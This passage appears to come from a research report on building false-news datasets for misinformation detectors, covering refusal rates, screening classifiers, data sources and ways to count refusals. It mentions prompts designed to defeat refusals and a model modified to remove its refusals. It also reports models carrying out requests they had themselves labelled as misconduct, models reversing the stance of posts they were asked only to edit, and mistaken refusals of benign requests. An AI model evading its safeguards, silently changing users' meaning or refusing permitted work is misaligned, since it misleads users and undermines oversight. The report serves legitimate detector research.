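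Some of the gap may also arise because the same claim is more plausible in some countries than in others. One template asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus, which has caused outbreaks in several African countries but would be surprising in Australia. A model could reasonably treat the story as more plausible when it is set in one of those African countries. Two members of the team looked up 50 randomly chosen requests and agreed that only 2 could be read as true, but this check did not measure how believable the other 48 were for each country.

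### The person or group in the claim

Who or what a claim was about made a larger difference than the country did, at least in English. Llama wrote 41 percent of the requested articles when the blank was filled with the name of a public figure, 58 percent for politicians, 77 percent for countries, 84 percent for news agencies, 86 percent for nationalities and 88 percent for religious groups. A training set built from these replies would contain far fewer lies about named people than about whole communities.

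This result could come from safety training against defaming individuals or from better knowledge of famous people, and the study cannot separate the two. The claims also differed between categories, and only 19 templates concerned religious groups. In Turkish the range was much narrower, from 83 percent for public figures to 94 percent for news agencies, so whatever protected famous people in English was mostly absent in Turkish.

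Whether a model refuses also depends on the general subject, though more for some models than others. Huang and colleagues asked for misleading text in different ways, including some designed to get round refusals. They found that, across all of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced much less misleading text about health, politics, public safety and identity groups than about finance and the environment. Grok wrote freely on all six subjects, and Qwen refused most requests on all of them.

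### What screening classifiers flag

Most refusals of harmless requests can come from a screening classifier rather than the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5 on a set of benign requests that look harmful. A classifier blocked 17.4 percent of them and the model refused a further 6.2 percent, so the classifier accounted for 73.7 percent of the mistaken refusals.

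Khan and colleagues ran all their filled-in templates through the three generations of Llama Guard. Each was a request for an article on a false claim, so they expected a good classifier to flag all of them.

| Language | Llama Guard 3 (% flagged) | Llama Guard 2 (% flagged) | Llama Guard 1 (% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Arabic | 46.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| English | 42.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
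| Nepali | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| French | 37.8 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Turkish | 33.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| Farsi | 31.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Igbo | 9.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The third version flagged 42.6 percent of the requests in English but only 9.1 percent of the same requests in Igbo. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of training data in languages with little text. That explanation fits Igbo better than Urdu and Arabic, in which the classifier flagged more requests than in English.

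A classifier with a defamation category can detect that a request accuses someone of wrongdoing without determining whether the accusation is true, so the increase in the third version did not require any new ability to tell true from false. The test included only requests about false claims, so the results do not show how often Llama Guard would flag a journalist's request for an accurate article about a scandal.

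ShieldGemma, a rival screening model from Google, performed no better when researchers gave it a custom rule that text must not contain demonstrably false claims or promote conspiracy theories without evidence. It flagged 6 percent of the English requests and none of the Igbo ones.

### Announced and unannounced falsehood

A model may refuse to write false text because the user explicitly asks for it, which the model can tell from the wording alone. If the user presents a false claim as true, the model must first determine that the claim is false before it can refuse on that ground.

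ChatGPT could refuse Chen and Shu's open requests for misinformation just by recognizing what they asked for. It had to recognize that a claim was false to refuse their requests to paraphrase or expand it, and it refused none of those. The GlobalLies requests also require models to recognize false claims, and they are a severe test because the claims circulated in 2025, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o came out in 2024. The models could reject a claim that contradicted something they had learned, but they could not know whether a minister had made a particular statement the following year.

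Khan and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge by having Llama search the web for each claim, read five documents and decide whether the claim was factual before writing anything. For comparison, they added 400 requests based on true claims from the same fact-checkers. Without the search, Llama wrote nearly all the true articles and most of the false ones. The search cut the number of false articles by up to 53 percent, but it also blocked many true ones. For American claims in English, the system rejected 34 percent of the true claims and accepted 11 percent of the false ones. For Nepalese claims in Urdu, it rejected 85 percent of the true ones. When the documents were inconclusive, the system tended to treat the claim as false.

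The difference between the two abilities puts a candid researcher at a disadvantage. Suppose two people want the same article about an invented town called Alderbridge. The researcher explains that she is training a detector and needs a false news report that the town's water board hid the results of lead tests. The other person asks for a news report on how the Alderbridge water board hid the results of lead tests, without saying that he made the story up.

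The model has no information about Alderbridge, so it cannot check either story. It can refuse the researcher because she has told it that the report will be false. The second request looks the same as one from a local reporter with a true story, so a model that refused it would also have to refuse the reporter. The two requests could produce identical articles, but the researcher would label hers as false and use it to train a detector, while the other person could publish his.

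Stating a good purpose does not reliably prevent refusals. In the cyber-defence study, Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8 percent of the requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised defenders, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. Students may have mentioned it more often when the task was delicate. But when the researchers removed the statements and left the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the statements themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that adding words suggesting an educational, professional or authorised purpose did not lower refusals in the model they tested. Neither study concerned misinformation, and both used a few words of justification rather than a full account of a research project.

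Models also refuse requests for help with scientific misconduct more often when the requests are open about the facts. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, rewrote 32 such requests to state the facts that the finished text would hide or misrepresent. The misconduct stayed the same, but the refusal rate across eight models rose from 49 to 65 percent. The models were right to become more suspicious, since the added facts showed that somebody would be deceived. A researcher who openly asks for false text gives the same warning sign, but wants the text for a misinformation detector.

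A model may also identify a problem with a request and still fulfill it. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the eight models whether fulfilling each request would involve misconduct, then sent the requests normally in separate conversations.

| How openly the request described the misconduct | Recognised as misconduct (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most openly | 98 | 85 |
| Least openly | 91 | 33 |

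When asked, the models labelled 91 percent of the least open requests as misconduct, yet they carried out 66 percent of those. About three in five of all replies to the least open requests (0.91 × 0.66 = 0.60) therefore helped with something that the same model had labelled as misconduct. The models may not have made that judgement while writing the replies, because the question came in a different conversation. They also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, so the 91 percent partly reflects a general tendency to apply that label.

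Models differ greatly in how often they carry out requests they recognise as misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 5.9 percent of such requests and GPT-4o 72.5 percent. Telling the eight models to consider first whether a request would further misconduct raised their average refusal rate from 58 to 87 percent, while mistaken refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2 to 6 percent.

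## Ways to obtain the data when a model refuses

When a model refuses a request, the researcher can leave that item out. *From Generation to Detection* (2025) did this in building a collection of health news with five models. The finished collection has 5,791 items from existing datasets and 28,955 generated by the models. Some outputs were missing because a model had refused or had returned an empty text or a black image, and the paper kept a generated item only if all five models had produced it. This rule makes the models easy to compare, but a single refusal removes the item for all of them. If each model independently refused 10 percent of the requests, only 59 percent of the items (0.9⁵) would remain. In practice, the losses would fall mainly on the subjects that models refuse most often.

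Researchers who need the items a model refuses to write have other ways to get them, which differ in how much new false text someone has to write.

### Archives of checked claims

The easiest option is to use existing false claims, since fact-checkers have already collected and judged thousands of claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, publishes an article on each claim it checks, giving the evidence and a verdict. For *MPCG*, Chong, Tang and Tung (2025) collected 22,408 of these articles.

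Professionals who investigated the claims assign the labels in a fact-checking archive. But fact-checkers choose doubtful claims, so accurate ones are scarce. After Chong and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six verdicts into three, they had 13,527 false claims, 6,618 half-true ones and 2,263 true ones. They had to drop more than two thirds of the collection to make the three classes equal in size.

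Archives also need cleaning. The team used GPT-4o-mini to separate the background to each claim from the fact-checker's evidence, then checked 50 results by hand. They found no problems in 36, but in nine others the background still contained parts of the debunking, which would reveal the answer to a detector.

Old claims are also a limited guide to new ones. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 5,090 English claims that fact-checkers published in 2024 with 4,298 from 2023. Depending on the topic, only 1 to 5 percent of the 2024 claims shared much wording with any 2023 claim on the same topic. The form of claims was more stable. The most common form was a statement that some picture or video shows a particular event, which a detector that reads only text can do little with. Such statements made up 12.3 percent of claims in 2023 and 14.9 percent in 2024.

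Some kinds of falsehood are rare in archives. Of the false claims that Kanaan and colleagues examined, only 2.1 percent directly asked the reader to do something, such as send money. *Fighting Fire with Fire* also points out that many languages have no fact-checking site.

An archive contains mostly human writing, but detectors trained on it may still work on machine-written text. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, trained detectors on stories checked by GossipCop, a site that covered celebrity news, and tested them on articles written by ChatGPT. Detectors that had seen only human-written stories, both true and false, did almost as well on the machine-written ones. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *MegaFake*, ran a similar test with stories from the same site, but all nine of their detectors scored below 50 percent accuracy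 on machine-written news. Part of the disagreement may come from the way Wang and colleagues labelled their data.

### Rewording known falsehoods

A team with a few hundred checked claims can create more examples by rewording each claim and keeping its label. Older programs do this with word edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or deleting one at random, or with back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back. These programs cost almost nothing to run and have no safety training, so they never refuse. But their edits can make a label wrong. Deleting "not" from "garlic does not cure flu", for example, produces a false claim labelled "true". Rewording also adds no new claims to the dataset.

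Language models can reword stories more freely. In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied how machine-written news affects the programs that recommend articles to readers. They had GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B each produce 28,024 articles from GossipCop stories, with three levels of freedom. At the lowest level, the model paraphrased a story. At the middle level, it rewrote the story to be more convincing, and at the highest, it wrote a new article from the headline and main content.

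Every generated article inherited the label of its original. To check whether these labels still applied, three annotators compared 400 articles with their originals. At the two lower levels of freedom given to the model, all the articles described the same event as the original. At the highest level, 92 percent of GPT-4o-mini's articles and 90 percent of Llama's did, and the researchers checked the labels of the rest by hand. Inherited labels are therefore less reliable when the model has more freedom.

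Hu and colleagues generated true news only at the lowest level, because the higher levels might have introduced errors. All the articles from the two higher levels are therefore fake. A detector trained on the collection might learn to recognise the style of those levels instead of falsehood.

MegaFake has a related problem, because the generation method alone determined each item's label. Wang and colleagues gave fact-checked stories from GossipCop and PolitiFact to two model families, GLM and Llama. To make fake news, the models restyled an article, changed details in a true one, merged a true article with a false one, or wrote a new article from a short message. To make legitimate news, they polished or summarised true articles. The models produced 129,085 fake items and 41,706 legitimate ones.

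But the restyled articles include true stories that a model retold in a sensational or emotional tone without changing their meaning, and MegaFake labels these as fake. Based on the published counts, they seem to number about 29,000, or 22 percent of all the fakes. Sensational wording can mislead readers, but a detector that judged only whether a story was true would get these articles wrong. This may help explain why detectors trained on human-written news did so badly on MegaFake.

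### Changing a true article

A researcher can create a falsehood that no archive contains by putting an error into an accurate text. People did this before language models could. *Fighting Fire with Fire* cites FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The journalists who wrote fake Urdu news in 2020 also worked from genuine articles.

Hired writers do not refuse for the reasons a model does, and they can work in languages that models handle badly. Researchers can label each article as false because they commissioned it to be false. But the cost rises with every article. If a writer needs an hour for each one, 550 articles take 550 hours. A small group of writers will also repeat their habits, and their work does not show how machine-written falsehoods read.

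A researcher can specify a kind of error and quickly get hundreds of examples from a language model. *Fighting Fire with Fire* collected articles from CNN-News18, an Indian news channel, and used models to summarise them in about 100 words. The dataset has 5,964 correct summaries and 989 false ones, divided into four kinds of error. The paper then trained several detectors to identify whether a summary was correct and, if not, which kind of error it contained. BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for classification, performed best. The examples below are invented, and all alter the sentence "Dr Shah, the town's health officer, said 12 people fell ill after the fair."

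| Kind of error | Invented example | False summaries | BERT's F1, summary only | BERT's F1, with an article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "The 12 people had drunk from a poisoned well." | 230 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| False attribution | "The mayor said 12 people fell ill after the fair." | 261 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Wrong quantity | "Dr Shah said 120 people fell ill after the fair." | 195 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
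| Misrepresentation | "Careless officials let 12 people fall ill at the fair." | 303 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

BERT's average score across these four classes and the correct summaries was 0.57 from the summary alone and 0.63 when it could also read the best-matching news article. It was good at recognising bias, which affects the wording of a whole summary. A wrong number barely changes the wording, and BERT hardly improved at detecting these errors even with an article to compare. Going by its published precision and recall, it labelled about a third of the false summaries as correct when it didn't have the article.

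Even these scores may be too high. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries because it was better at them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the correct ones because GPT-4 cost about 15 times as much. BERT could therefore have gained part of its score by telling the two models apart. Using the same model for both classes would have removed this shortcut.

The method also depends on the source article. The team made summaries with wrong quantities only from articles containing more than ten numbers, and biased summaries only on topics where it was possible to take sides, such as the war in Ukraine. Rumours with no accurate original, such as a story about a secret cure, are harder to produce this way.

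In specialised fields, someone also has to check whether the altered text is wrong. *MisSynth* (2025) applies a similar approach to health. A model receives a claim, an accurate premise, an excerpt from a scientific article and examples of faulty reasoning about it. It writes new faulty arguments and labels each with its type of fallacy. No medical expert reviewed the arguments, so some may be sound or mislabelled.

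### Invented people and organisations

A model may be less likely to refuse if the false story is about an imaginary clinic. Such a story wouldn't harm anyone in particular if it leaked from a dataset, as a story about a real clinic could. The models that Yu and colleagues tested almost never refused to promote false claims about invented products.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses invented subjects for a different reason. It tests whether language models trust reliable sources over unreliable ones, and if the documents had described real events, a model could have answered from memory and ignored the sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore invented 200 US government agencies, 200 crimes and 200 natural disasters. They chose GPT-4o to write the documents because it could convincingly imitate sources as different as an encyclopedia and an anonymous conspiracy theorist.

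In one test, a model reads two documents that disagree about a number. For example, an encyclopedia-style article might give an imaginary disability institute a budget of $11 billion, while a piece of fan fiction mentions $9.5 billion. A model that weighs its sources properly should answer $11 billion. Researchers can generate new documents whenever they suspect that newer models have seen the old ones during training.

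In such a set, the researchers define which claims are false. The institute doesn't exist, so the figure of $9.5 billion is wrong only because they decided that the encyclopedia was right. A detector that reads each claim on its own can't learn anything about truth from these examples, because nothing in the text or in the world contradicts them. It needs a reference document to compare them with.

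Invented material can also make a test too easy. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the test with 413 pairs of real news articles, adding a made-up detail to each pair, and the models generally did worse. The researchers suggest that the articles in each real pair were harder to tell apart because both came from news sites and read alike.

Kanaan and colleagues used fictional organisations to study whether AI assistants act on false instructions. They wrote 196 false notices about payments, passwords, schedules and similar matters, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same organisation. Pairing keeps the sender and subject the same in both classes. But an assistant cannot check whether a fictional office has really moved a deadline, so acting on a false deadline notice is weaker evidence of carelessness than sending someone a password.

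### Models that seldom refuse

Some studies need new false claims about real people and events. Chong and colleagues, for instance, studied how political claims change as people with different views retell them. The standard Llama 3.1 8B frequently refused their requests, so they switched to a version that someone else had modified to remove its refusals. McCutcheon and Brogly, however, got only one refusal from Llama 3.1 8B in 2,000 requests for fake headlines, so a model that suits one project may be useless for another.

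The modified model rewrote 678 PolitiFact claims over three rounds from the viewpoints of a Democrat, a Republican and a moderate. Generating and labelling the resulting 10,170 claims took about two days with one rented graphics processor and GPT-4o-mini.

The weakness of this method is its labels. A retelling can make a false claim more accurate or a true one less accurate, so the request no longer determines the label. Chong and colleagues had the standard Llama 3.1 8B compare each new claim with PolitiFact's evidence and choose a label. With these labels, the F1 score of the detector that did best on the original claims fell from 71.7 to 36.1 percent, little better than guessing among three equal classes. The new claims may have been harder to judge, but wrong labels would also have lowered the score.

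Models can refuse again at this stage. Wang and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to classify news as legitimate or fake, and it refused so often that its accuracy was between 1 and 3 percent. They attribute the refusals to its safety training. In Kanaan and colleagues' archive comparison, Llama 3.1 8B declined to rate the credibility of 28 of the 956 news items and claims, and 27 of those 28 were false claims.

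Chong and colleagues are unusual in saying that they chose an open-weight model to avoid refusals. Wang and colleagues instead say they chose GLM and Llama because both had outperformed models such as GPT at similar sizes. Hu and colleagues picked one open and one proprietary model to represent the two groups. Refusals may also have influenced these two teams' choices, but that is a guess.

The same caution applies to *Breaking Bad*, a workshop paper about COVID-19 posts from Gab AI, a lightly moderated chatbot service run by the far-right social network Gab. The researchers used two kinds of prompt to produce persuasive false posts, then tested whether existing methods could detect them. Methods that used no examples consistently failed, while those that used carefully chosen examples and step-by-step reasoning did much better. *Breaking Bad* presents unmoderated services as the threat it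 studies, so the researchers would have needed Gab AI's output even if every other model had complied.

For other purposes, such a service is a risky source. A news report on downes.ca lists instructions that Gab's default chatbot disclosed, including to oppose vaccines and call climate change a scam. If the posts came from that chatbot, they may reflect the arguments its owners prefer more than the range of rumours about COVID-19. The owners can also change the instructions at any time, which would make the study hard to repeat.

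A model that complies may still write nothing false. Kanaan and colleagues had four models, two from OpenAI and two open-weight, write misleading accounts of recent events in politics, public services, health, finance and education. GPT-4o-mini then scored the 10,794 accounts and kept the 8,201 (76 percent) that seemed believable and likely to spread.

Two annotators then checked 150 of the accepted texts and found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The eight misleading texts contained an invented statistic that came from the researchers' own instructions. Because the sample contained no verifiably false texts, their share of the whole collection is probably below 2.5 percent. The annotators often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, but agreed completely about which texts were problematic.

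The selection step may have contributed by rejecting some false texts, since it rewarded believable writing and did not include a fact-check. The models may also have avoided writing falsehoods without openly refusing, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done in the study by Huang and colleagues. Kanaan and colleagues used the collection to study how believable the texts seemed to models, and did not treat the collection as false. They wrote the 196 notices separately.

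### Prompts designed to defeat refusals

Some studies have used prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, for example, used such prompts after GPT refused a plain request for a fake summary. Wei and colleagues note in their survey that these attempts can succeed despite safeguards.

The team withheld the details of its prompts for ethical reasons, so nobody else can produce a comparable dataset or check whether the prompts affected the writing. If they did, a detector could learn traces of the prompts that ordinary misinformation lacks. A developer can also block a prompt at any time, which would leave researchers unable to finish a dataset in the same style. And if the prompts work better on some subjects than others, the dataset will still have gaps.

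### A plan for 2,000 health claims

Suppose a team wants to train a detector that reads a short health claim with a reference passage and decides whether the passage shows that the claim is false. They plan to collect 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims without trying to bypass any refusal. That is enough for a first version, though Wang and colleagues found that detectors improved steeply until they had about 20,000 training examples.

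| Source | False claims | True claims | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check archives and official guidance | 600 | 600 | 60% |
| Controlled changes to accurate health articles | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| Invented clinics and products | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Archives get the largest share because they contain falsehoods that people actually spread. If 8 percent of PolitiFact's claims concern health, as in Khan and colleagues' collection, the archive that Chong and colleagues used would supply about 1,080 false health claims but only 180 true ones. The team would have to take the other 420 true claims from official health guidance. It should have people rewrite these as ordinary posts, or the detector might learn to treat formal language as a sign of truth. At five minutes each, the rewriting would take 35 hours and cost $525 at the $15 an hour that Kanaan and colleagues paid their annotators.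 The team would also have to remove the fact-checkers' verdicts from the reference passages.

The controlled changes supply errors that are rare in archives or hard to detect. The team might ask for 120 wrong quantities, such as a tenfold dose, 120 false attributions and 60 fabrications. Wrong quantities and false attributions should make up most of the set because BERT did worst on them. The same model should also paraphrase 300 accurate statements, so that its style appears equally in accurate and false text. Someone with medical training should read all the altered claims, because a changed dose can still be within the safe range.

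The detector has to use the reference passage to judge claims about the invented clinics and products, since it can't have seen them before. For each clinic or product, the team writes a short record, a claim that agrees with it and a claim that contradicts it. A tenth of the data is enough for this, because the detector will mostly judge claims about real medicines.

Each source supplies as many true claims as false ones, so the detector can't judge a claim by its source. Su and colleagues found that detectors trained without this balance missed most fakes from the source they hadn't seen fakes from. When half of the true training articles were machine-written but all the fake ones were human-written, the detector caught only 20 percent of machine-written fakes. When all the fake ones were machine-written instead, it caught only 26 percent of human-written fakes.

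About 40 percent of the claims in this plan are machine-written. Su and colleagues recommend a lower share of machine-written news in training than in the material the detector will judge, so the plan would suit a team that expects about half of that material to be machine-written. The conflicting results from MegaFake are a reason to try other proportions before relying on this one.

### Which source suits which aim

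| Research aim | Suitable source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect rumours that people already spread | Fact-check archives | Few true claims, and old claims seldom return |
| Make a detector less sensitive to wording | Word edits, back-translation or paraphrase | No new claims |
| Detect particular errors, such as wrong quantities | Controlled changes to true articles | Misses rumours that have no accurate original |
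| Build a detector for a language with no fact-checking site | Hired writers | High cost per item and a narrow range of styles |
| Test whether a model uses the evidence it receives | Invented people and organisations | Cannot test knowledge of the real world |
| Study how claims about real events change in retelling | An open-weight model on the team's own computer | Every label needs checking afterwards |
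| Study what a lightly moderated service produces | That service | Its owners' slant, and changes without notice |

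## Checking the generated text and the detector trained on it

A model asked for 1,000 false articles rarely produces exactly that. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) presents ManyFake, a benchmark of 6,798 fake news articles based on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. After the first round of generation, two researchers read 480 articles and flagged 49.

| Problem | Articles |
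|---|---|
| The model refused | 7 |
| The text pointed out that it was fictional | 7 |
| The text corrected the false claim | 17 |
| The researchers could not confirm the text as true or false | 18 |

Refusals made up only a seventh of the problems, but they are the easiest to find, so a team should remove them first. It can then look for disclaimers and reversed claims, confirm that the remaining "false" items are false, and compare what is left with what it requested.

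### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test an automatic method of counting refusals by comparing its labels with human labels. When most replies are compliant, even a poor method can have a high rate of agreement. For example, the two LLM judges that Khan and colleagues tested matched human labels about 90 percent of the time. But people had labelled about 88 percent of the replies as compliant, so a program that always answered "complied" would have matched about 88 percent of the time.

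Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which analyses refusals in training data, gives the formula

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Zugecova and colleagues searched PerDisNews, the collection of personalised false articles, for "noise", such as stray computer code, using both a pattern search and an LLM judge. The two methods agreed on 84 percent of the texts, but the search flagged about 17 percent and the judge about 6 percent. If both had flagged texts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.17 × 0.06 + 0.83 × 0.94 = 0.79 of them. Kappa, the agreement corrected for chance, is therefore only (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.24, which is poor. For refusals, the methods agreed on 97 percent of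 the texts, compared with about 76 percent expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.89.

By the same reasoning, if Khan and colleagues' judges reported refusals as often as people did, the judges' 90 percent accuracy would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.5.

A high kappa between two automatic methods shows that they agree, but both could miss the same refusals. A high kappa can also hide a disagreement about one model. In PerDisNews, the phrase search found more than twice as many Falcon refusals as the judge.

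### Phrase lists, classifiers, LLM judges and people

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. The phrases matched 53 of the 94 refusals that human readers had identified and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The list wrongly flagged only 4 other replies.

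A classifier trained on labelled refusals can recognise refusals with less familiar wording. On the same 200 replies, a classifier called the SORRY-Bench judge found 87 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 other replies as refusals. Its agreement with the human labels (kappa 0.80) was close to the human readers' agreement with each other (kappa 0.81).

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a phrase search did much better, with a kappa of 0.80, but the WildGuard classifier reached 0.93. Both figures exclude replies on which the human readers disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to classify. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made classifiers are trained on general datasets and may miss refusals worded in ways specific to a particular application.

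A team can adapt an LLM judge to its task by writing a suitable instruction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used one to find refusals among social media posts that models had rewritten. They had it check whether each text could itself be a post, so a moralising post passed but an apology to the user did not. They ran the judge twice and removed a text if either run classed it as a refusal. This worked better for them than phrase matching.

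LLM judges vary widely in accuracy. Li and colleagues used one that matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies. GPT-4 did much worse when Vykopal and colleagues used it in 2023 to find refusals and disclaimers. Two human readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, but GPT-4 agreed with the human readers at only 0.45. In the 840 texts that both GPT-4 and people checked, GPT-4 flagged 116 as containing a refusal or disclaimer, while the human readers flagged 61.

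Combining several automatic judges does not remove this tendency to overcount refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares a panel of automatic judges with three human readers on 50 replies. The panel agreed with the majority of readers on 45 replies and reported a refusal in the other five, where most readers saw none.

| Method | Source | Agreement with people (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
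| Phrase list | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5 | 0.54 |
| Phrase list | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0 | 0.80 |
| Trained classifier (SORRY-Bench judge) | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 90.0 | 0.80 |
| Trained classifier (WildGuard) | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 96.3 | 0.93 |
| LLM judge | Li and colleagues | 95.0 | 0.86 |
| Panel of automatic judges | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 90.0 | 0.80 |

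The studies used different replies, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

False alarms matter most when refusals are rare. The SORRY-Bench judge wrongly flagged 13 of 106 replies that were not refusals, or 12.3 percent. Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of a team's requests. With the same error rates, the judge would flag 16.3 percent of the replies, and fewer than a third of those would be refusals. The team could estimate the true rate with

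*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *m* is the share of replies flagged, *s* is the share of real refusals that the method finds, and *f* is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. Here *r* = (0.163 − 0.123) / (0.926 − 0.123) = 0.05. The formula corrects the count, but somebody still has to read the flagged texts to decide which to keep.

The team should measure *s* and *f* on its own replies, separately for each language. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked 320 of an LLM judge's refusal labels in each of several Indian languages. Kappa ranged from 0.85 in Tamil to 0.91 in Hindi, except in Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so correcting a few recurring errors would have helped considerably. Khan and colleagues' judges were also less accurate in Igbo than in the other languages.

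Some teams resend failed requests until they succeed. For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from summaries of real news. They regenerated articles that were too short and, at the end, all those that contained warnings. Resending requests fills the gaps in a dataset but hides the refusals. If a model refuses a request with probability *p* each time, a team needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, which is 1.1 when *p* is 10 percent and 2.5 when it is 60 percent, yet the finished datasets would be the same size. Text that the model wrote only after several refusals may also be unusually mild, so the team should record the number of attempts for each item.

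### Disclaimers

It can be hard to tell a disclaimer from a refusal, especially when a model declines and then writes part of the article. In the Falcon texts, GPT-4 reported far more disclaimers than the human readers did, but only 17 refusals compared with their 35. It probably classed some refusals as disclaimers, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 flagged 69 texts across the two categories combined and the human readers flagged 46.

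When a model adds a warning to a false article, a team can often delete the warning and keep the article. Wang, Koneru and colleagues used fixed rules to remove explicit notices that a text was synthetic or fictional, along with explanations and other material outside the article. A team that does this should apply the same rules to its true articles, or the detector may learn to recognise traces of the cleaning. Deleting a notice is not enough when the article expresses doubt throughout, because the article might not be false. An example is a story that says a cure "supposedly" works, according to "unproven" reports.

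### Reversed claims

A refusal classifier will usually miss a text that reverses the claim, because the model has written an ordinary article or post. To find these texts, a team has to compare each one with the claim it was supposed to support. In the ManyFake sample, 17 articles corrected the false claim, more than twice the number of refusals.

Models can reverse a writer's position even when asked only to edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave models human-written posts to improve and told them to preserve the meaning. They then used automatic classifiers to measure each post's position before and after editing.

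| Model and subject | Posts changed from against to in favour (%) | Posts changed from in favour to against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, acknowledging climate change | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, feminism | 18.8 | 0.9 |

The classifiers were correct on 92 percent of human-written posts on climate change and 82 percent of those on feminism, so some of the apparent reversals may be errors. But both language models changed posts far more often in one direction than the other. If a team used Gemma to reword climate posts, most of the reversals would probably be in the posts that deny climate change, so the wrong labels would be concentrated in the "false" half of the dataset.

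An LLM judge can help with this check, but not all judges are accurate enough to decide whether to keep an individual text. When Vykopal and colleagues scored how far each article disputed its narrative, two human readers' scores had a correlation of 0.80, while GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human average. GPT-4 sometimes confused arguments for a narrative with arguments against it. The researchers concluded that its scores were useful for comparing models but unreliable for single texts. Because a filter has to judge single texts, a team should test its judge on articles that people have already read, and have people read the doubtful cases.

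Even a few reversed claims lower the highest score a detector can achieve on a test set. Suppose half the items are labeled "false", but a share *e* of those are true. A perfect detector would disagree with the wrong labels, so its measured accuracy would be 1 − *e*/2. It would score 98.2 percent if 3.5 percent of the "false" items were reversed, as in the ManyFake sample, and 87.5 percent if a quarter were.

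### Is the "false" item false?

A text can support the requested claim and still contain nothing that a fact-checker could call false. The sample that Kanaan and colleagues checked, for example, contained no verifiable falsehoods. Even people find these texts hard to check. When two of the study's annotators sorted the same 60 texts into four categories, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.15) because they often disagreed about which texts were unverifiable. A team should therefore decide in advance how to handle unverifiable texts, for example by giving them a third label or leaving them out.

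Wang, Koneru and colleagues used phrase searches and a language model to remove refusals, notices of fiction and corrected claims from the whole ManyFake dataset. They report that 96 percent of the sample then passed their quality check. Removing the 31 articles with those problems leaves 449, of which 431, or 96 percent, had no flagged problem. The other 18 are apparently the articles that the researchers could not verify. Because the pass rate leaves out the 31 articles, it is a poor measure of how many bad articles the automatic filters missed in the rest of the dataset.

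Filters can also remove good examples. Kanaan and colleagues used a model to select believable texts. When the topic and event were the same, it accepted 90 percent of texts written as news reports but only 45 percent of those that told the reader to do something. A detector trained on the selected texts would have few examples of false instructions to learn from, such as a message telling people to move their savings.

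Some altered articles are false in ways that make them too easy to detect. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B list the facts in articles about COVID-19 vaccination, change them and rewrite the articles to match. They judged that seven of ten examples presented the changed facts coherently and accurately. One rewritten article credited its figures to the "Illinois Department of Food and Beverage" instead of the state's health department. A detector could learn to spot such odd names, but that would not help it recognise a plausible false claim about a real health department.

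### When refusals fall unevenly

After removing the failures, a team should compare the remaining texts with its original list of requests. Suppose it requested 500 false texts about gardening and 500 about vaccines. Suppose also that the model refused 10 percent of the gardening requests and 60 percent of the vaccine requests, with no other failures.

| | Gardening | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 |
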